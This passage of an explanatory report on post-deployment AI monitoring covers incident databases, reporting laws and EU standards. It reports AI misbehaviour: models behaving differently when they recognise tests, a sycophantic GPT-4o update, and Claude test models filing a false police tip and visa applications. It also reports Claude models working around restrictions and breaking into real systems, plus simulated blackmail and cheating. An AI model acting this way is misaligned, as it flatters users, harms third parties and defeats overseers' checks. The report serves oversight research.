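Comparisons over time are also distorted. If the previous version recognised only 20% of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour was 1.62%. The developer would report that misbehaviour had fallen by 70% when customers had seen no improvement. Pairing the results question by question wouldn't reveal this, since both versions answered the same recognisable questions.

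A developer can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized a test and report those cases separately, although a model may recognize a test without writing so. A better check is to compare how often the tested behavior occurs in tests and in a sample of real conversations after release. Test recognition could explain a fourfold difference, but so could differences between what testers and customers ask. Until a developer has made that comparison, it should treat a good safety test result as only a provisional estimate of the model's behavior after release.

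### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI updated its default model, GPT-4o. Users soon complained that the model praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones (VentureBeat, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, 2025).

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing an update. The results on fixed datasets looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, so they had no data to support their concern. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

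The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update had added a training signal based on the same kind of ratings, so the model had been trained partly to please users before it passed the test.

OpenAI changed the standing instructions late on Sunday, three days after the rollout began. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results look good.

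### Two sets of faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made its AI model, Claude, give worse answers in August and September 2025. The bugs were in the infrastructure, not the model itself. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third sometimes dropped the most likely candidate when the software was choosing the next word. An older workaround had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

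Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and an initial release to a small group. These checks missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began to report problems in early August, but until late that month their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

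The routing bug illustrates how an average can hide a fault. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. Suppose the right servers give a bad answer 10% of the time and the wrong ones 30%. The standard sample-size formula then gives:

| What the tester compares | Bad answers | Graded answers needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, with 0.8% misrouted | 10% and 10.16% | About 555,000 |
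| All traffic, with 16% misrouted (the worst hour) | 10% and 13.2% | About 1,600 |
| Right servers against wrong servers | 10% and 30% | About 60 |

Testing each group of servers separately would make the fault easy to find, if someone thought to divide the traffic that way. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, after which their next messages were likely to go to the same wrong server.

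Anthropic responded with tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, a check for unexpected characters, and a plan to run quality tests continuously on the live systems. Testing the live systems would have been the most relevant to the routing bug, because a test on a correctly configured server can't detect that customers are reaching a different one.

Similar complaints returned in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks" and that some users had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in the product around the model. Developers who used Claude through Anthropic's programming interface weren't affected, so a benchmark run through that interface would not have detected the problem.

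In the first change, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster, after its own tests showed only a slight loss of quality. Users thought that it had become less intelligent. The second was a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. An unrelated change in how staff saw the reasoning had hidden it in most of their sessions.

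The third change, an instruction to keep replies short, passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. That test existed or was easy to build, and it could have stopped the release, but staff didn't run it beforehand.

| Fault | Introduced | Corrected | Days |
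|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September, on some platforms later | 30 or more |
| Stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Faulty choice of words | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | 9 to 18 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
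| Limit on length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The faults that lasted longest either affected few requests at first or looked like an acceptable compromise. Sycophancy, by contrast, reached everyone at once and was obvious in a single conversation. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model separately, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the exact version customers get.

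### What each kind of check is good for

Outside validation is the only one of these methods that counted the cases a system missed, because the researchers had patients' records and their own definition of sepsis. But it is slow. The Michigan data ended in October 2019, and the results appeared 20 months later. The four-site study of Epic's second version came out more than three years after that version was released. A vendor of language models would have replaced its product several times in that period.

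Repeated benchmarks are quick and cheap, and a customer can run them without anyone's permission. They are best at showing that something changed and roughly when, but they can't identify the cause. A badly chosen set of questions can also make a change in how a model tends to answer look like a collapse in ability, as happened with the prime number questions.

Only the company can say which server, instruction or training signal was at fault, and which internal checks the system had passed. But companies choose what to publish, and outsiders can rarely verify it. A handful of accounts also can't show how often such failures happen, since nobody knows how many others went unnoticed or unreported. In all three accounts, the companies relied heavily on users' complaints to detect the problem. Users can notice when a chatbot flatters them or forgets what it was doing, but complaints wouldn't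 reveal the lender's errors, because an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects has no way of knowing that the refusal was a mistake.

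## What does incident monitoring add?

Users' complaints exposed most of the faults in ChatGPT and Claude described above. In *incident monitoring*, a team regularly collects reports of harm or near harm from complaints like these, as well as from news stories, court filings and a company's own logs. The team works out what happened in each case and changes the system or its tests.

Incident reports can cover harms that nobody chose to measure. For example, the OECD lists a case from May 2026 in which fake AI-generated images harmed students in Đồng Nai, Vietnam. Such images may be exactly what the user asked for, so they could pass a test of image quality.

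Other harms depend on people or on other software. A model entry in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes an emergency bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated legal errors. A benchmark can measure how often a chatbot invents court cases, but not how often lawyers cite those cases in filings. The guide also mentions a support chatbot that someone manipulates into transferring control of an account. A bank could grade that chatbot's replies every day and still miss the problem, which is that the account software lets the chatbot transfer control.

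### From a false police tip to a new test

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test that required it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model had no information to give, but it filled in the form and wrote "I may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

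**Detection.** The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never passed on, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department said in a statement that technology companies must take steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Better log searches would help Anthropic notice such events sooner, while a reporting deadline would shorten only the time it then takes to tell anyone.

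Delay also gives a fault time to recur. Anthropic told the US State Department on 8 October that a testing model had submitted one visa application through a public form in May and 19 more in August (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The department processed none of them. If Anthropic had spotted the May application within a few weeks and cut off web access then, the police tip and the August applications probably wouldn't have happened.

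Events this rare are hard to find by reading samples. Anthropic had earlier scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a wider scan found a fourth case, from January 2026, which the first scan had missed.

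**Triage.** Next, someone has to decide how serious the event is and whom to tell. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts its cases into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins. It also briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

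The outcome and the behaviour need separate ratings, though. This tip did little harm because it was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police. A more convincing tip could have led police to investigate an innocent person, even though the model's mistake would have been the same.

Anthropic attributes most of its cases to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation fits the cases in which Claude accessed data that required a fee. It fits the police tip less well, because the test had told the model to make up a task on a real page and carry it out. The test's design seems at least as important a cause.

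An investigator can check a suspected cause by changing it and rerunning the case. After the break-ins, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 wasn't in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Mistaking the real world for a simulation therefore can't be the whole explanation.

**Correction.** *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations and said it was modifying its training. Cutting access works immediately but protects outsiders only from Anthropic's tests. Customers also let models use the web, so the change in training matters more in the long run, though it is much harder to verify.

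**Regression test.** A test for this fault could work as follows:

1. Copy the tip page to a private server, so that nothing reaches the police.
2. Give the old model the original task many times, to confirm that the test reproduces the fault. Suppose it sends a false tip in 5% of runs.
3. Run the new model 100 times. If its rate were still 5%, the chance of 100 clean runs would be only 0.6%.
4. Add other sensitive forms, such as visa applications, in case the model has learned to avoid only this one.
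5. Add harmless forms that the model should submit, so that a model which refuses everything fails.

### Three public collections

Most organisations see only their own incidents. Three public collections cover many companies, but they differ in what they count.

| | AI Incident Database (AIID) | OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | MIT AI Incident Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public reports that people submit and edit | News stories, processed automatically | Reports in the AIID |
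| Inclusion rule | A specific event in which AI helped cause harm or near harm | Actual harm (an incident) or plausible future harm (a hazard) | Same as the AIID |
| Coding | Editors tag the developer, deployer, harmed party and system | AI writes the summary and explains the label, with fields such as severity and autonomy | A language model applies five classification schemes |

AIID editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. For near harm, they require a chain of events that could readily have caused harm if something outside the system hadn't intervened. A robot moving dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but it usually doesn't count if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. The police tip might qualify because the spam label on the tip website, which is outside the AI system, stopped it.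 But an editor would have to be persuaded that the tip could readily have led to harm.

The OECD's rule for including entries is broader than the AIID's. For example, the OECD entry *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) covers blackmail and cheating in simulations, with no real-world harm. The AIID would normally file such a finding as an "issue" or leave it out. Combining the two collections therefore mixes laboratory findings with injuries. It also counts many events twice.

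Even within the AIID, the number of incidents depends on how editors decide what counts as one incident. Ten news stories about one crash make one incident. A coordinated campaign can be recorded as a single incident, or as one incident plus several smaller ones. The 20 visa applications could reasonably be one entry or two. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) concludes that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable.

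MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) measured how far this uncertainty affects classification. Two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. A plot of "severe incidents per year" therefore relies on a judgement that two experts often make differently.

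The team then compared labels from eight language models with the labels the reviewers agreed on after discussion. On EU risk level, four of the models did worse than chance. After the team clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the reviewers on all five schemes. But the team developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for new ones. MIT plans a larger study with incidents held back for checking.

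The comparison is also more lenient to the models than it looks. Suppose two reviewers are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, with independent errors. They will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If their discussion always arrives at the right answer, a model that is right 70% of the time will agree with that answer more often than the reviewers agree with each other, despite being less accurate than either of them.

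### Why counts are not rates

Stanford University's AI Index, which draws on the AIID, counted 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. These totals can still change, because the AIID keeps adding incidents from past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) points out. The bigger problem is that a rise of 55% says little about whether AI became more dangerous. Roughly:

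reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone reports

Three different changes could double the reports from an imaginary product:

| | Before | More use | More reporting | More harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 200 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Harms per million uses | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Share reported | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Reports | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

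The product became more dangerous only in the last column. A public database has the bottom row and seldom any of the others.

The share of harms that reach a database also differs by place and type. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented, and harms inside private organisations to be underrepresented. A person the lender wrongly rejects is unlikely to make the news. Coverage also depends on how much time editors have, and *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) is the first in a series of posts on the database's need for money. Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts to compare safety without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of the bias in coverage.

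Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many events are missing by comparing two lists. If one list has 200 incidents, another has 100, and 50 appear on both, then the first list includes half of the incidents on the second. This suggests that it includes about half of all incidents, for a total of about 400. But the method assumes the lists are independent. Two lists that both rely on the news will overlap too much, so the estimate will be too low. The MIT tracker can't serve as a second list because its incidents come from the AIID.

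Reporting systems for medical devices depend less on journalists. In the US, the FDA requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days, and hospitals have reporting duties too. But somebody still has to connect the harm to the device. The FDA's public database also doesn't record how often people use each device, and the agency warns against calculating rates from it.

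Automated vehicles have better exposure data. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Its crash data don't include miles driven, but California collects mileage from companies that test there, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its own. Suppose a company reports 50 crashes over 25 million miles one year and 80 over 50 million the next. Its crash rate has fallen from 2 to 1.6 per million miles, even though the number of crashes has risen by 60%. Comparing that rate with the rate for human drivers takes more care, because people often don't report minor bumps and may drive on different roads.

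Providers of language models know how many requests they handle, so they could publish similar figures, but choosing a unit is harder than it is with miles. An agent might take 200 actions, such as submitting a form, in one conversation, so incidents per conversation would make it look riskier than a chatbot that only answers questions. Incidents per action might be fairer for comparing two agents, while incidents per completed task would be more useful to a customer deciding whether to use one.

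### Who has to report?

Three laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, with quite different thresholds.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems on the EU market | Developers of frontier models, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
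| What they report | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shorter deadline | 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
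| Start | Originally August 2026. For uses such as credit scoring, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 | In force since January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers tend to want to fix a fault at once, so the lender would need to save the model, its settings and its logs first.

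California's "critical safety incidents" are mostly events that kill or injure people, such as harm from a stolen model or from a developer losing control of one. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The false police tip doesn't seem to meet that threshold. It probably wouldn't count under Article 73 either, since it happened in a developer's own test and caused no serious harm.

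On 9 October 2026, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's disclosures by calling it mandatory for AI companies to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that this was the task force's first "action". Aydogan notes that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force repeated the demand a week later and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

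The best argument for mandatory reporting is that some incidents are visible only to the company. The police had the false tip in their records for 81 days without knowing that an AI model had written it. Voluntary disclosure also puts honest companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic searched its logs, published what it found and received a week of negative coverage, while a competitor that never looked would have had nothing to disclose. MIT points to aviation, healthcare and nuclear power, where incident reports have helped companies and regulators find recurring risks.

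A duty to report may discourage companies from looking for incidents. The deadlines in all three laws depend on when the company learns of an incident, so a company that checks its logs once a year can meet a 72-hour limit and still report a fault a year after it occurred. Reporting thresholds are also hard to set. If they are low, regulators will have to read thousands of trivial reports, but if they are high, regulators won't learn of near misses like the police tip. Reports can also help attackers. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its report partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

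Keeping reports confidential would address most of the security risk. The incentive not to look for incidents is a more serious problem, and a shorter reporting deadline would not reduce it. Mandatory reporting of serious harm seems justified, but it needs to come with a duty to search for incidents. Near misses may be better suited to something like the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots report mistakes confidentially and gives them some protection from penalties. Both kinds of report would be more useful if they also included how many times the system had been used.

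## How do standards and laws turn monitoring into a duty?

The deadline for reporting an incident starts only once somebody notices the incident. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to look for problems. They must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*.

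### Who has to monitor, and what

A *provider* is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or uses it under its own name. A lender that builds its own credit model is a provider, and the Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk. If the lender buys the model, the supplier is the provider and the lender is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses the system. The supplier needs the lender's help, because only the lender knows who repaid. Article 72 lets the provider use data from deployers, and Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions.

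The data must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and robustness. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. For example, if the lender tightens an AI fraud filter, different applicants will reach the credit model. The monitoring effort should be proportionate to the risks.

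The provider has to write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. The Act originally required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan by February 2026. EU lawmakers have since replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility. But this may make two lenders' plans hard to compare. Banks can add the required elements to the monitoring they already do under financial services law, if this protects people equally well.

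As part of risk management, Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate risks that emerge from the monitoring data and take measures against them. If monitoring shows that self-employed borrowers default much more often than the model predicts, the lender has to reassess that risk, choose a remedy (such as sending those applications to a loan officer), test it, and keep monitoring the group.

### When the duty starts

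The current dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the main high-risk rules because standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Systems | Main high-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
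| AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Article 72 is in a chapter that the Omnibus didn't postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* therefore treats it as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. That's right on a literal reading, but the duty applies to very little so far, because the postponed part contains both the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. The Act also exempts systems released before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

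That exemption could last for years. If the lender releases its model in November 2027 and doesn't change its design, it won't have to monitor the model under Article 72, but it will if it releases the same model in January 2028. The exemption also gives the lender a reason not to rebuild an exempt model that is getting worse, because a significant change would make all the high-risk rules apply to it. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

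### What EN 18286 adds

Article 72 leaves most of the details open. EN 18286, the quality management standard that the Commission cited in the Official Journal in October 2026, supplies some of them. CEN's June catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), predates the citation and marks the standard "Not Harmonized". Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that the citation creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system that covers post-market monitoring.

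CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) requires monitoring from a system's release until nobody uses it. The provider must draw on information from logs, complaints, deployers and regulators, and track whether its measures against each risk are working. If the provider can't detect faults without the deployer's help, it must include suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions for use where needed to reduce risk.

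The draft also requires the provider to define in advance what counts as a breach of its quality objectives. New York's bias audits have no such rule. The draft lists four kinds of definition, which the lender might use as follows:

| Kind of breach | The lender's definition |
|---|---|
| A single event | The system sends out a refusal that a loan officer had overruled |
| Several events in a set period | Ten complaints in a month about wrong income figures |
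| A shift over time | The gap between actual and predicted defaults grows for four quarters in a row |
| A value outside a tolerance | Actual defaults are more than 20% above predicted defaults |

After a breach, the provider must contain the problem, find its cause, check whether its other AI systems have the same fault, and review whether the correction worked. However, the provider sets the numbers, so a lender could write 50% instead of 20% in the last row and still follow the procedure, though it would have to defend that choice in its risk management.

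The provider must also review planned and unintended changes to its system. A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not plan in its first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment for such a change. The draft therefore describes *pre-determined changes*, which the provider tests and documents beforehand. If the lender's documentation explains how it will recalibrate the model each quarter and what results it will accept, the recalibration doesn't count as a substantial modification.

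### The unfinished risk standard, and ISO/IEC 42001

EN 18286 relies on a second standard, prEN 18228, for the details of risk management, and prEN 18228 is still a draft. The May 2026 version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), describes risk management as a continuous process throughout a system's life. Its section on activities before and after release covers collecting information, reviewing it and acting on it. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German public enquiry ran until 11 November 2026. The Commission hasn't cited the draft in the Official Journal.

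The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it doesn't specify acceptable levels. It defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and expressly excludes risks to the organisation itself. Under this definition, the lender assesses a wrongful rejection by the harm to the applicant, even if the lender loses only a few euros of profit.

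ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires organisations to decide what to monitor, how and when, and outside bodies can certify that they meet the standard. But Smith reports that the EU's AI Office judged it not fully aligned with the final AI Act, so it isn't one of the EU's harmonised standards. A lender certified to ISO/IEC 42001 gets no presumption of conformity with the Act, but can reuse much of the work. The draft of EN 18286 takes its procedure for correcting breaches largely from ISO/IEC 42001, and an annex shows which clauses correspond.

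### ETSI's method, step by step

None of these documents explains how to turn a legal requirement into a daily measurement. ETSI, one of the three official European standards bodies, attempts this in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026), which is a Technical Specification, not a harmonised standard. ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act doesn't explicitly mandate this method, but expects future harmonised standards to require continuous assessment. The draft of EN 18286 requires active and systematic monitoring but lets the provider decide how much to automate.

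The method has six steps:

1. **Scoping.** The organisation lists every requirement that applies to the system, from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies. If two conflict, the law takes precedence over harmonised standards, which take precedence over industry practice and internal policies.
2. **Operationalisation.** It translates each requirement into something measurable. It starts with broad qualities, which must include accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and avoidance of unwanted bias. It then identifies the risks to each, writes specific requirements, and chooses metrics, limits and measurement methods. It has to justify each limit and state how often it will check it. The result is a file that software can read.
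3. **Automated evidence.** Software collects data such as logs, model parameters and samples of outputs, and calculates the metrics. This happens on a schedule, whenever a new model goes live, and after events such as a security anomaly.
4. **Comparison with thresholds.** The software compares each result with its limit and records any deviation.
5. **Status report.** The report links each result to the requirement it tests and to the evidence. The organisation then issues, adjusts or revokes the system's conformity status.
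6. **Follow-up.** Someone corrects the problem, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

People still approve the method at the start and review the results. They approve the method again only when the system, its data or its requirements change significantly.

In a traditional audit, by contrast, auditors spend a limited period interviewing staff, reading documents and observing the work, then write a report. If the lender is audited once a year, a fault that starts at a random time lasts six months on average before the next audit, compared with three and a half days before the next weekly check. But a weekly check catches the fault only if it measures the right thing. An auditor who talks to loan officers might learn that they ignore the model's warnings, which nobody had thought to measure.

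ETSI allows three levels of independence in assessment. A provider can assess itself, give its results to an outside assessor, or seek certification. The certification body could read the evidence automatically and renew or revoke a "living certificate". Under the AI Act, the lender would normally assess itself because, among Annex III systems, the Act currently involves outside assessment bodies only for those that use biometrics.

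### A forecaster that fails its check

ETSI illustrates the method with two imaginary systems. One forecasts next week's sales of thousands of products for an online retailer. The team fears that customers' behaviour will change, so every day it compares the training data with current data using the Population Stability Index (PSI), with a limit of 0.20. In the first week of August 2025, PSI reaches 0.27 and stays above the limit for three consecutive days. The forecaster becomes "non-conformant (temporary)", and the team has until 15 August to retrain it on recent data and update how it scales the inputs.

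ETSI lists accuracy as one of the qualities this check protects, but PSI doesn't measure accuracy. The forecasts could still be as accurate as before, for instance if the retailer has started selling more of a product whose sales are easy to predict.

Unlike the lender, a retailer learns within days whether its predictions were right, so its team could set a limit on the forecast error itself and use PSI as an early warning.

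PSI also can't show whether retraining worked. If the team keeps comparing current data with the original training data, retraining won't lower PSI, so the forecaster may remain non-conformant even if its forecasts recover. If the team switches to the new training data as its reference, PSI will fall even if the forecasts are still bad.

### An assistant that passes

ETSI's other example is an assistant that summarises customers' support requests and drafts replies. It might reveal personal data, such as names and phone numbers, so its answers and logs must contain none in readable form. The team accepts a rate of up to 0.5%, because detection tools raise false alarms and a limit of zero would be impractical. In July 2025, a scanner finds personal data in 0.3% of the outputs and log entries, so the assistant passes.

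Whether it deserves to pass depends on the scanner:

measured rate = true rate × share of leaks caught + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

The same reported leak rate of 0.3% can reflect different true rates, depending on the scanner's errors. If the scanner catches half the leaks and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.3% ÷ 0.5 = 0.6%, so the assistant should fail. If it also flags 0.2% of clean texts, the true rate is only about 0.2%, and the pass is correct.

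The team could check the scanner by planting 200 pieces of personal data in test outputs. If the scanner finds 100 of them, the 95% range for its detection rate is about 43% to 57%. If the scanner raises no false alarms, the true leak rate would then be between 0.53% and 0.70%, and the assistant would fail at any rate in that range. This assumes the planted data are as hard to find as real leaks.

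The measured rate is also less certain when fewer texts are scanned. If 0.3% means three flagged texts out of 1,000, the 95% range for the rate is roughly 0.1% to 0.9%, even before allowing for missed leaks. Combining replies and log entries can hide a problem. If the scanner flags 20 of 1,000 replies and 10 of 9,000 log entries, the combined rate is 0.3%, but the rate for replies is 2%, four times the limit.

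ETSI's own rules partly address this by requiring an organisation to identify sources of uncertainty in its measurements, including any AI in the measuring tool. This scanner uses AI to recognise names, but the example's measurement record has no entry for uncertainty. The report would be more useful if it gave the scanner's detection rate next to the 0.3%.

### Approving updates in advance

In the US, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the FDA before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Seeking authorisation each time would be slow for a model that needs retraining several times a year. In December 2022, Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit authority to approve *predetermined change control plans*, which cover planned changes in advance. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December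 2024.

In a three-part plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

Suppose a company sells software that finds tumours in scans, and its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners. Each new version can go live only if it finds at least 90% of the tumours in a test set and raises no more false alarms than the old version. If the plan covers only adults and the company wants to use the software on children, it has to go back to the FDA.

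The plan also needs to limit repeated attempts. If new versions really find 89% of tumours and the company tests each on 500 fresh cases, each version has about a 26% chance of reaching 90% by luck. The chance that at least one of five versions passes is 78%.

The draft of EN 18286 has nearly the same three parts for pre-determined changes: a description, a step-by-step procedure with limits for the test results, and an impact assessment. The main difference is that the FDA reviews and approves the manufacturer's plan, whereas a lender that assesses itself under the AI Act approves its own.

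A manufacturer can't tell from a change control plan when a device needs changing. The tumour software might perform worse if a hospital buys a different scanner, even if the manufacturer changes nothing. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which metrics to use and what should trigger a response, but it presented this as a discussion rather than as proposed requirements. So the FDA has a more developed system for approving updates than for detecting that a device needs one, whereas Article 72 starts with detection.

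### Should conformity checks be automatic?

In its announcement, ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that change through updates, retraining and new data. Evidence from deployed systems supports this. For example, an annual audit would probably have missed all three faults in Claude Code.

Automation also makes results easier to compare over time. ETSI requires organisations to keep each result linked to the original requirement and to record the date and version, which New York's bias audits often left out. Organisations also need to keep the evidence long enough for auditors to check it. The support assistant's team keeps its scans for 180 days, so an auditor who comes once a year couldn't recheck most of the results.

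A more basic objection is that some requirements are hard for software to measure. ETSI assumes that organisations can turn the standards, laws and ethical guidelines they select into metrics for any type of AI system. That is plausible for downtime or default rates, but much less so for whether a refusal letter gives an applicant a real chance to challenge the decision. A lender could measure the share of letters that contain a reason, and score 100% even if applicants can't understand the reasons. Once a metric determines the official status, staff also have an incentive to improve the metric instead of the letters.

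Another weakness of self-assessment is that the provider chooses the metric, sets the limit, runs the check and announces the result. ETSI requires a justification for each limit, but this helps only if somebody independent reads it. The problem is worse for systems with other companies' components, because ETSI lets a provider import a supplier's conformity status automatically. If the supplier of the chatbot's model accepts a 1% leak rate and the bank accepts 0.5%, the supplier's "conformant" status doesn't show that the model meets the bank's limit.

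False alarms also matter more when they affect a certificate. If a lender checks 20 independent metrics every week, each with a 1% false alarm rate, at least one will raise a false alarm in about nine weeks of the year. If each alarm suspended the certificate, customers would soon ignore the suspensions, and the lender would be tempted to loosen its limits.

The lender could avoid most of this by having software flag failures and a person decide on the status by a fixed deadline, so that nobody can leave a failure unresolved. An outside assessor should approve the metrics and limits beforehand and occasionally test the measuring tools with planted errors. Automatic suspension makes more sense for a few severe and unambiguous failures, such as a chatbot showing one customer another's account balance.

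Another objection is cost, because an organisation must have monitoring infrastructure, technical and legal expertise, and a named person responsible for each system's risks before it can use the method. A large bank already has most of this, but a ten-person company that sells a recruitment tool may not. The AI Act requires monitoring only in proportion to the technology and its risks, so the small company could start with a spreadsheet, a monthly sample of decisions and a written rule for when to withdraw the tool.

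## What do the standards leave unsettled?

A small company that starts with a spreadsheet still has to decide what to put in it, which specialists also find hard. A participant in one of the workshops that Rao and colleagues ran for NIST said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

### How NIST looked for gaps

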